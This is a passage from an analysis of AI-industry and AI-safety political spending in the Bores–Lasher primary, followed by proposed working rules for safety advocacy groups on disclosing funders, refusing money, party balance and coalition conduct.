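The figures for the three pro-Bores committees add up to roughly $19 million, which matches the total in Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*. If Public First's later figure of $15 million is right, the total was closer to $21 million. The difference may come from another committee in the network or from spending reported after the primary. Transformer also corrected its figure for You Can Push Back, which it first gave as $3.8 million. National totals need similar care because commitments can exceed known spending. Leading the Future announced $140 million in commitments at the start of the campaign but is known to have spent $54 million.

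Lasher had been the favorite from the start, so his win does not show that $8 million from the industry beat $19 million from safety donors. The retiring congressman and the governor both endorsed him, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg provided at least $10 million, which made the two sides nearly equal in money.

The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him famous. When Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025, traders on the prediction market Kalshi put his chance of winning at 10 percent and Lasher's at 61 percent. The day before the vote, they put Bores at 31 percent and Lasher at 68 percent. Both men gained as other candidates faded, but Bores gained more. The safety money mostly arrived late, so nobody can separate its effect from the publicity's.

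Leading the Future got less from the result than it had paid for. Lasher said in his victory speech that he would not take his cues from either side's AI companies, and he supports a national moratorium on building data centers. OpenAI's employees were so angry about the race that Brockman canceled a planned $25 million donation. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, announced in October that he would not give again.

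The safety side's funding also hurt it. Because the money came partly from AI company employees and indirectly from Anthropic, Lasher could present the contest as a quarrel between two companies. Leicht observes that races that attract AI money tend to become about AI, and that congressional leaders have responded by encouraging members to avoid taking a position. Candidates who read about the Bores race may decide that if they support safety rules, both sides will spend millions of dollars and they will lose control of their own campaigns.

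Leicht expects much more of this money, because employees of AI companies will become very rich when those companies go public. He wants them to fund many separate groups, some conservative, some pro-technology and some in favor of a pause, so that opponents can't attack them all as one network. Defenders of a single large network answer that scattered groups lack the power to win a hard fight. They have a point about elections, where a small group can't match Leading the Future. But Leicht's approach looks better for persuading legislators in both parties, since a Republican senator and a Democratic union member are unlikely to trust the same organization.

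### Working rules

Groups should publish the names of their funders, and of the people whose salaries or videos they pay for, before anybody asks. Horizon's fellows became a scandal partly because a reporter had to explain who was paying them. Small donors to a controversial group may have good reasons to stay anonymous, but a donor who provides a tenth of the budget should be named.

A group should also decide in advance which money to refuse. An organization that judges whether frontier developers are safe should take no money from them, because officials can't tell whether the money influenced its judgment. A super PAC can reasonably accept company money, as Public First did, if it admits that it will look less independent. It should still refuse any donor who wants the power to approve its positions. Depending on one rich person is risky even if that person sets no conditions, as Leading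 the Future found when Brockman withdrew.

Party balance requires more than a few donations to the other party. Public First supported Celeste Maloy, the Republican behind the SAFE AI Act, who can help the cause more than several Republicans in safe seats who haven't thought about AI. Charities can't support candidates, but they can seek bill sponsors from both parties and find arguments and spokespeople that conservatives trust. The Engagious results suggest that warnings from company leaders won't be enough.

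Before joining a coalition, a group should write down any compromises it would accept but its allies would not, and tell them. A safety group that might accept preemption in exchange for strong federal rules could have opposed the 2025 moratorium with everyone else, then declined to sign the letter telling Trahan to reject any deal. Its allies would have been annoyed, but they would have known its position. The group should also insist on approving anything published in its name. A partner who had read Trahan's draft should have refused to appear in the advertisements against her.
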